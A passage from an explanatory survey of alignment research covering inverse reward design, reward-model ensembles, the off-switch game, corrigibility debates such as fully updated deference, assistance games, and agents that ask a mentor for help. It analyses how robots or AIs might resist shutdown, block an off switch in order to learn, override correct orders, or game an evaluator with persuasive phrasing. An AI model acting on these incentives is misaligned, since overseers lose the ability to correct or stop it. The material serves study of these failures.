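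| Classifier | The output of a program trained to recognise only dirt, grass and target | Much harder for every method |

The third result is the most impressive, since neither Alice nor the robot had any concept of lava. The designer's reward came from fitting a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Many other weightings produce the same behaviour on those terrains but give very different scores to a lava cell, whose numbers follow another pattern. Some of these scores are very low, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava.

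A classifier hides this pattern because it labels every lava cell as dirt, grass or target before the robot evaluates the cell. With several lava cells on a map, there is a fair chance that at least one looks like a target. The robot also has to work out how its uncertainty about the reward passes through the classifier, which makes the inference harder.

The test favoured caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The only unfamiliar terrain was also deadly. Programs also simulated the designer throughout, so the designer's mistakes fitted the robot's assumptions better than a person's might.

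In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked real people to write a separate reward function for each training environment, then combined these by treating each one as evidence of a single true reward. Across a grid world and a robot arm, people took 51% less time on average than when they had to find one reward function that worked in every training environment, and the result had 70% less regret in new environments. The robot maximised expected reward, so the improvement didn't come from caution. But the participants were trying to reproduce a route shown on the screen, so the study doesn't show how well people can express their own preferences.

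### Asking about what the tests left out

Inverse reward design lets the robot recognise gaps in what the designer tested, but it doesn't fill them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that repeatedly asks the designer to choose among a few reward functions.

In one example, Alice is designing an agent that buys plane tickets. The best flight in training costs $7 and has no stops. Alice writes a reward function that penalises price and the number of stops, and the agent picks that flight. But she left out her dislike of flying overnight, and the agent later buys an overnight ticket. Inverse reward design can't infer this dislike, because all it learns from the stated reward is that the $7 flight was best in training. The new method therefore asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. With one, the agent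 would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but choosing the $8 flight shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

The program selects the question with the largest expected information:

uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

The second term rules out questions that Alice would answer almost at random. In simulations with 20 features, asking small questions led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, even when the program picked the questions at random. Choosing them by the formula reduced regret further and often identified the true reward function.

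But comparing bad flights can only help with features that appear in at least one training flight. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn how bad lava is from a map without lava, however many queries it makes. Villin and colleagues' maze learner had the same problem with a room that was locked in every maze.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, moved the questions to the environments that the robot meets in use. The robot groups these into batches and asks one or more questions for each batch. A person answers each question separately for every environment in the batch, and the robot plans cautiously until it has the answers. In one simulation, each new batch contained features that earlier batches had lacked, and the robot found the true reward function after about 40 answers. It needed between 10 and 30 when every feature was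 present from the start. The 2018 method, limited to one environment, came close after about 50 answers but never found the reward function exactly. Liampas's method solves the lava problem if the robot survives its first encounters with lava and someone is available to answer its questions.

### Where the method breaks down

The true reward function has to be among the robot's hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that sees each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so any weighted sum of colours that penalises red lava and green grass also penalises a yellow target. Choosing cautiously among such reward functions would not give the robot a good one.

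Inference also takes a lot of computation. To calculate Z(w), the robot has to consider every reward function that the designer could have stated and plan a route for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations, such as planning a route with the stated reward and then running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated that route β times. Active inverse reward design needs less computation, because the sum covers only the few options in each question and the program can plan for those in advance. All of these experiments used small problems, though, and planning for thousands of reward functions would be far harder for a robot in a real house.

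The most practical difficulty is that a cautious robot may do nothing useful. It avoids unfamiliar terrain whether it contains lava or gold, and adding hypotheses can only make the worst case worse. In Liampas's simulations, some cautious robots stayed close to where they started. They lost a lot of reward until they were nearly certain of the true reward function, and then the loss almost disappeared.

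Liampas also tried subtracting the variance of the reward from its average, and a mild version of this worked better than planning for the worst case. But a heavier penalty on variance can lead to absurd choices. Suppose one option is worth 9 or −1 at even odds. Its average is 4 and its variance is 25, so subtracting the full variance gives it a score of −21. The robot would then prefer a guaranteed loss of 5, which scores −5, even though the first option never loses more than 1. A robot can avoid this problem by deferring to a person when it is unsure, if a person is there to take over.

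### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models can't calculate a probability for every reward function that fits their data. The nearest practical equivalent is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same human comparisons, with different random choices in training, and treat disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty.

Early tests of reward model ensembles went very well. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used five reward models, with a much larger one standing in for human judgement. They scored each answer by the average of the five, by the lowest score, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules prevented over-optimisation when choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers from a language model. Under reinforcement learning, they also required a small penalty for moving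 away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. If r is an uncertain reward, its cautious value is

−λ · log(average of exp(−r/λ))

A very large λ gives the average, and a λ close to zero gives the worst case. If r follows a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2λ. Hahami and colleagues take λ from the penalty on moving away from the starting model, though they note that the two numbers could differ. Here is the value of the lava shortcut when lava costs 10 with probability 0.2:

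| λ | Cautious value of crossing | Average minus variance/2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.92 | +0.92 |
| 10 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 5 | −1.12 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −5.39 | −7.00 |
| 0.1 | −6.84 | −79.00 |

The robot crosses at the two highest settings and goes round at the others, although its beliefs about lava are the same at every setting. The −79 in the last row is far below the worst possible outcome, which again shows the fault in the variance rule. With an ensemble of reward models, this formula can help developers decide how cautious to be, but it relies on the models disagreeing about the answers that are actually bad.

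Preferences inferred from demonstrations often don't generalise to new situations. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models trained on real human comparisons. Some ensembles had five members that differed only in the last stage of training, while others had members that also differed in pretraining, which made them more varied. On a summarisation task, the best of several attempts beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time when chosen with a single reward model, 87.3% with the less varied ensemble and 90% with the more varied one.

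However, reinforcement learning with even the more varied ensembles produced flawed outputs. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers in the training data but in roughly half of the trained chatbot's answers. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and vague when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these flaws, so disagreement between members could not reveal them.

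In Lavaland, inverse reward design allows for a lava penalty of 10 because nothing has ruled it out. But an ensemble of five networks allows for it only if one of them happens to have learned it, and networks with similar training tend to make the same predictions about unfamiliar cases. If five networks had learned the feeding robot's reward from the same recordings, all of them might well have rated a spoon behind the patient's head as acceptable.

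Theory published since then supports this explanation. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the effect of averaging more reward models from the same training process. The resulting language model approaches the one produced by the process's average reward function, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of reward models. If the process is unbiased, that is the best language model available under the same penalty. If the process is biased, adding reward models only makes the language model follow the bias more closely.

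Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this in terms of correlated errors. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5σ². Disagreement measures only the part of the error that the judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared part from the scores alone, because raising an answer's true quality and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged.

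In the main experiment, a weak language model wrote 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems, and judges chose among them. Only about 37% of the problems had a correct attempt. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of problems with a correct choice by 2.8 percentage points. Averaging the judges' scores led to a correct choice on 10% of problems, and no more elaborate rule, including taking the lowest score, was clearly better. Ensembles therefore provide some of the benefit of inverse reward design, but much less than one might expect from Lavaland.

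They also take a lot of computation to run. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls this prohibitive for large language models that train on newly generated answers, and proposes a single reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating uncertainty, but doesn't test them by training language models. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that other methods may also be overconfident about answers far from the training data.

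Evidence from outside the ensemble seems to help more. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on maths problems, with a reward based on how likely an evaluator was to rate the answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued and the model learned to write things like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four different evaluators' verdicts didn't prevent the collapse, but using one evaluator and showing it the true answer to 1% of the problems largely did.

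## A robot that lets a person switch it off

An ensemble of reward models can't reveal an error that all its members share, but a person watching the system may notice it. This only helps if the system lets the person intervene. A robot that maximises a fixed reward function has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't earn more reward once it is off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if someone switches it off first.

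In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences instead of pursuing fixed objectives. A machine should remain uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. If someone then reaches for the off switch, the machine can treat this as evidence that it was about to do something the person doesn't want.

### A reward function that only one player knows

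The mathematical version of this idea is the assistance game, in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. In the form that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives it, each player sees what the other does, and at every step both earn

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for the person's preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it as it watches the person.

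Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the demonstrator isn't trying to teach the robot. In an assistance game, the person has a reason to teach, because they do better if the robot understands them. The courier, for example, might take the agent along to the second town, because it would learn more from one trip there than from fifty at home. The robot also has a reason to learn, so its designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for learning.

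### What the robot gains by waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to a single decision by a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, which is 1, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly informed person would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7. A robot that wants what is best for the person therefore does not disable the switch.

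Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the other options if the person always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would help or do harm. Such a person switches the robot off only when the action would have done harm, so a shutdown loses nothing by the robot's own standard.

The result depends on the person's decision giving the robot information about the action's value. If lightning had a 30% chance of disabling the robot while it waited, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 70% as much as acting immediately. A robot that regarded people as a similarly random hazard would disable its off switch.

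Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

This is better than acting at once until e reaches about 0.46, when the person is barely more reliable than a coin toss. But the robot tolerates far fewer mistakes if it is more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Error rate below which waiting is better |
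|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | None |

A robot that is certain what it should do gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge to decide whether to switch it off, and does worse if it waits for anyone less reliable. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

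People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The Boltzmann-rational rule allows for this. With β at 0.1, a person would allow the good action 73% of the time and the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting would be worth 4.4. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to the value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot)

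The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. For the robot to let the person switch it off, the first term must be larger than the second. This requires the robot to be uncertain about the value of its action and the person's decisions to depend on that value.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain about what the person wants as its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot has to choose which action to propose, and if it has a hundred options and no idea which of them the person wants, it will usually propose a bad one.

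The robot also needs to know what the person's decision is based on. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should if certain conditions hold. These include that the agent knows everything the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

### When obedience costs value

A robot that can judge when a person is wrong may also do better by ignoring some of their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step, learns about the person's preferences from the orders, and decides each time whether to obey.

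Suppose a person always prefers coffee but absent-mindedly orders tea one morning in five. A robot given this error rate receives eight orders for coffee and two for tea. The odds that the person prefers coffee are then about 4,000 to one (4⁶), so the robot brings coffee even when the person orders tea, whereas an obedient robot would bring the wrong drink one morning in five.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that always obeying is best only if the person never errs. As the robot learns from the person's orders, it ignores more of the mistaken ones, until it obeys only those that are best for the person. People with worse judgement can eventually gain more from such a robot, but it takes longer to learn from them because their orders are less informative.

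The same reasoning can go badly wrong if the model leaves something out. The person may really want tea on the two mornings in ten when they have a sore throat. A robot whose model omits sore throats would receive the same orders, calculate the same odds of 4,000 to one, and bring coffee on the mornings when the person needs tea.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but they still eventually did better than the robot that always obeyed. Features affect obedience because these robots can follow an order only if some reward function they can represent makes that order the best choice. Extra features make such a function easier to find.

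Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that it is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether it would have chosen the same action after hearing that order alone. A robot that picks the best-fitting reward function should nearly always pass this check if it has the right features. If it often fails, it keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features without making the others worse.

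### A mistake outside the robot's uncertainty

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is desirable that uncertain robots sometimes disobey. Milli and colleagues thought it was. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that it is a flaw, because people most need an off switch when the robot's program contains a mistake.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe course worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky course is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which gives either 2 or 54.

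The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and has exactly the right probabilities for it. But since the risky course looks better to it whatever θ is, no instruction can change its choice. Adding an off switch partway along the risky course doesn't help. The robot believes that, whatever θ is, carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so it treats an order to shut down as a mistake. Even if the person always gives the best possible instructions, the average result across all the robots is about −1.

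Carey considers several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Program the robot to shut down on command | Works, with an average result of 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can go round the point where the switch works | The faulty robot goes round it |
| Give the robot a large reward for shutting down | Robots without the fault shut down too, so nobody gains anything |
| Make shutting down worth what the robot expected to earn otherwise | Works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, fails if it earns the robot a little |

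The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. A wrong prior does similar damage. Suppose the action in the off-switch game is good with probability 0.7, but the robot starts out 99% sure that it is good. The robot will then act without consulting a person who errs only 3% of the time. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting would have been worth 6.6.

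Carey also found a gap in the test for missing features. A robot might represent a good action and a bad one as the same action. It would predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then take the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

Carey concludes that the switch should depend on as little of the program as possible. A small, separate module that engineers could check line by line would shut the robot down even if the rest of the program was badly wrong. The robot would also need a reason not to remove the module, which the repairs in the table don't guarantee.

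### When the robot has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged as a limitation that the robot in their game can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the robot can block the switch and study the person until it knows whether the action is good, and that doing so reduces its payoff by c. This is worth 7 − c, while waiting is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot blocks the switch whenever c is less than 13e. If the person errs one time in ten (e = 0.1), the robot blocks the switch whenever c is less than 1.3.

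Eliezer Yudkowsky develops this point in an objection known as fully updated deference. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes an AI that considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be right. (Here, a utility function plays the same role as a reward function.) The AI starts to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that U₁ is wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right.

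Suppose the AI doesn't know whether U₂ or U₃ is the right function. A compromise between them would score 40 out of 100 on the right one, while the programmers, who know which it is, would score 60 without the AI's help. The AI should then accept the shutdown. But if it can avoid the shutdown, find out which function is right and pursue that one, it might score 90. It has this incentive even before it learns anything, because it can foresee that it will learn which function is right.

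Making the AI believe that it can never find out which function is right doesn't prevent this. The AI defers because it thinks people's behaviour depends on the right function, and in that case it can learn about the function by watching them. If the uncertainty really can't be resolved, the AI maximises the average of the remaining possibilities, as the robot in Lavaland did when it crossed the lava at a probability of 0.2.

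Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI does nothing wrong if it stops deferring because it has correctly learned what people want, just as good parents wouldn't leave because an angry toddler wanted them gone. They add that an AI with a long future would have good reason to learn carefully. If it expected to act for a billion years, spending a thousand years on one question would take only a millionth of its time.

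This reply works only if the AI reaches the right conclusion. Yudkowsky argues that an AI starting from any prior people currently know how to write down would probably reach a conclusion far from what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives one reason to expect this, since observing more behaviour cannot correct a false assumption about how people plan. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

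| | True preferences are among the robot's hypotheses | True preferences are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is still uncertain | Defers if the person is reliable enough | May defer, but can mistake a correct order for a slip |
| Robot has learned all it can | Overrules only the person's mistakes | Overrules correct orders too |

Some objections concern uncertainty itself. Even if the robot has a perfect model of the person, obedience has drawbacks and the robot defers less as it learns. Others, about sign errors and missing features, concern a wrong set of hypotheses, which can do harm while the robot is still uncertain. The problem of fully updated deference involves both, because a robot with no uncertainty left is dangerous only if its hypotheses are wrong.

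Many people who want an off switch want it as insurance against the robot's hypotheses being wrong, and uncertainty about θ provides little of that. A more modest defence of this uncertainty is that it gives people time to find and correct faults in the robot's model while the robot still defers to them. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* explains that Yudkowsky instead wants an AI that allows for its whole way of representing uncertainty being wrong. (A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down.) It isn't clear how to specify this, because any doubt that a programmer spells out becomes one more thing for the AI to update on.

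*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more practical problem that the off-switch result assumes the AI is already trying to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. The sphere agent had a correct reward function in training and still learned to follow its guide. The paper therefore proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept changes to the goal. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent several separate utilities in strict order of priority, including deference, keeping the switch working, and its ordinary task. Both approaches make deference part of the goal, so it doesn't depend on the robot remaining uncertain.

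### If there is no utility function to find

An assistance game also assumes that θ exists, so the robot can be uncertain about which utility function a person has but not about whether they have one. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that they may not have one. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so puts all outcomes in a single order. If Berlin was right, no such order captures everything people value.

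This objection is weaker for small decisions than for large ones. In the off-switch game, the person only has to judge whether one action is better than stopping, and people can often do that without a complete preference ranking. But if the person thinks that neither the action nor stopping is better, and that the two aren't equally good either, their decision may depend on their mood, and the robot will treat it as evidence of a preference they don't have.

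Spizzirri also argues that an AI can change what a value means. For example, an assistant might become so close to its users that they agree to things they would once have refused. It would still have their consent in the old sense, but perhaps not in the sense that matters. Spizzirri still considers Russell's proposal a real improvement on giving an AI a fixed target.

One response is to keep the assistance game but drop the assumption of a complete ranking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safety requires this. Its version of the off-switch game lets the robot defer to the person, block the shutdown or switch itself off, but still assumes a single utility function.

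Serving several people raises a further problem, because each of them may have a different θ. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that watches several people make choices and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Someone who knows this may exaggerate their preferences. For example, a person who slightly prefers a warm office might always choose the hottest setting so that the robot gives their preference more weight. That person has to sit in the heat while doing so, and Fickinger and colleagues explore how far this kind of discomfort discourages exaggeration.

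### What robots can compute

For years, the practical objection to assistance games was that they were too hard to solve, because the robot has to plan over everything it might learn as well as everything it might do. Two papers from July 2026 show that some versions are manageable.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game of many rounds between a person, whose preference can change from round to round, and an assistant that sees only what the person does. They give efficient learning algorithms for both players and prove that the average reward eventually reaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

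Learning can be slow. Halving the bound on the average shortfall from that 63% takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree on a code in advance. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round. Learning is much easier when the assistant sees the reward than when it sees only behaviour.

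*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a person can correct a robot with a single action. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last one.

If the person wants shape A, they must put their block at the side. If they want shape B, either position will do. A robot that uses ordinary IRL therefore only doubles the odds of shape A when it sees a block at the side. If it started with a probability of 0.2 for shape A, it raises that to 0.33, puts its own block on top and completes shape B. Whenever its initial probability for shape A is below one third, a person who wants shape A can't get it, however rationally they act.

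The robot can solve this by assuming that the person is choosing their action to inform it. Someone who wanted shape B could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a person who places a block at the side must want shape A. If the person is nearly perfectly rational, the robot becomes almost certain of shape A, whatever it believed at first.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signal and sending it has no downside for the person. They checked this result by calculation on the block example but didn't test it with people. Someone who wanted shape B and didn't know about the signal might well put a block at the side, and the robot would confidently build shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that responds strongly to people's actions still gives them more control over the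 outcome.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier experiments had fewer than 20. Only the person sees the plan of the house to be built. Both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks, and they share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

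A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain reward by keeping the person from building.

The AssistanceZero method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions and choose among them, much as a chess program does.

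Training the assistant also required a model of the person's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, using recordings of five people building houses. Models that built nearly optimally predicted people's actions poorly, while models that imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning worked best.

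With this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of each house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3% and saved the person only four actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. On average, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator at 1.7 and the human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others.

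This is a success at generalising to new people and to houses that weren't in the training set. However, the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and the assistant could represent any arrangement of blocks, so the true goal was always among its hypotheses. The game also had no off switch. The experiment shows that an assistant can solve a large assistance game when its hypotheses include the true goal, but the main dispute is about what happens when they don't.

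Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a person with a task hidden from the assistant, the two would talk, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when the request was unclear. It would also have less reason to deceive the person, because the judge would know the task. But the judge would also be a flawed language model, and the o3 experiments suggest that long training could teach the assistant to please the judge instead of the person.

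## Agents that ask when they are unsure

An off switch is only useful if a person is watching and notices the mistake in time. An agent that asks for help when it is unsure needs less watching, because it decides when to involve a person. This works only if the agent notices that it is unsure, asks a question whose answer would change what it does, and gets a correct answer.

### A mentor for the coin agent

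The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level is a good test of the first requirement. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran such an agent on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. At each step, the agent could choose its own action or ask a mentor to choose. The mentor was a second agent that had trained on levels of this kind. Reaching the coin scored 10 and anything else scored 0.

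The agent asked whenever a measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold. They tried seven measures:

| Measure | The agent asks when |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | Even its favourite action has a low probability |
| Probability of the chosen action | The action it is about to take has a low probability |
| Two versions with raw scores | The same, using the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities |
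| Entropy | Its probabilities are spread over many actions |
| Anomaly score of the image | The screen looks unlike the screens in training |
| Anomaly score of the internal state | The network's own summary of the screen looks unlike those in training |

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training. For example, a threshold that the agent would have crossed on 20% of training steps led it to ask on about 20% of test steps. They compared the measures at equal rates of asking instead of assigning a value to the mentor's time.

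Every measure led to better results than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. But asking at random steps did better than all five measures based on the agent's actions, and about as well as the anomaly scores. The agent mostly asked after reaching the wall at the right-hand end, where the level should have finished but hadn't. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, the only thing that had changed since training.

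To find out what a better rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained separate programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. An engineer couldn't do this in practice, because the test levels wouldn't be available in advance. Both programs did far better than any of the measures. The one given the screen image made the agent ask on 11.4% of steps with the coin and on none without it. The one given only the agent's internal state made it ask on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. This second program had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, so no measure of the network's internal state could have revealed that the coin was in the wrong place.

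In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports a 2026 rerun by Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor kept control for the rest of the level. This time the two best rules were the highest-probability measure and asking with a fixed small probability at every step. Anomaly scores and an ensemble of agents did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand it to the mentor. The average scores were all between roughly 8 and 10, so the agent must often have run into the coin by accident.

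Asking at random steps beats deciding at random at the start whether to ask, because an agent that follows the first rule is more likely to ask in levels that last longer. Suppose the probability of asking is 1% per step. An agent that finds the coin in 30 steps has a 26% chance of having asked by then, while one that is still at the wall after 300 steps has a 95% chance. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall had been a cliff, the agent would have needed to ask before it got there.

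### Why a wrong goal brings no doubt

An agent's action probabilities show how unsure it is about what to do next, given the goal it has learned, but not whether that goal is the right one. Running right succeeded in every training level, so nothing in training made the network less certain of that action. If the network also discards the coin's position, its probability of running right will be the same whether it is approaching the coin or leaving it behind.

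An agent could instead assign equal probability to two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. In training, the same actions serve both goals, so this agent would be just as confident there as an agent with only one goal. Beneath a coin on a ledge, however, it would need to jump up to reach the coin and run on to reach the end of the level. Its probabilities would split between the two actions, and a simple entropy threshold would make it ask.

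More data of the same kind doesn't create this sort of doubt, and neither does training several copies of the agent on the same levels. The copies can all learn to run right, just as every reward model in an ensemble can learn to reward lists. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a clear table and then finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The robot should ask, but training usually leaves a network with one way of behaving rather than a list of possibilities.

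Plaut wants designers to build agents that are uncertain about their objective, as in an assistance game, so that they have a reason to ask. He accepts that an agent with a settled goal of its own might avoid asking in order to get its way. He thinks asking for help should be part of an agent's training, and that supervisors can't rely on it to catch an agent that is already working against them.

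### How few questions are enough

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and its choice is permanent. Behind one door it will get a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the other it will get nothing. It can't try both to learn which is which. Most learning algorithms with guarantees learn by trying everything, so they apply only where mistakes can be undone.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor it can consult. They assume local generalisation, meaning that what the agent learns in one state also applies in similar states, but less reliably the more the states differ. They prove that in general the agent must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, in a standard technical sense, the agent can ask less and less often. It then follows a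 standard learning algorithm most of the time and asks when its state is too different from any it has seen.

Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the number of questions and the regret both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Regret here is the gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's, rather than the best possible reward. For example, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. The theorem covers environments where some mistakes are permanent and nobody can reset the agent to an earlier state.

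The proof also assumes that the agent can calculate exactly how similar two states are. This is hard in CoinRun because the coin is only a few yellow pixels. By most simple measures, a screen with the coin in the middle is very similar to one without it, so an agent using such a measure would treat the level as familiar and run past the coin without asking for help.

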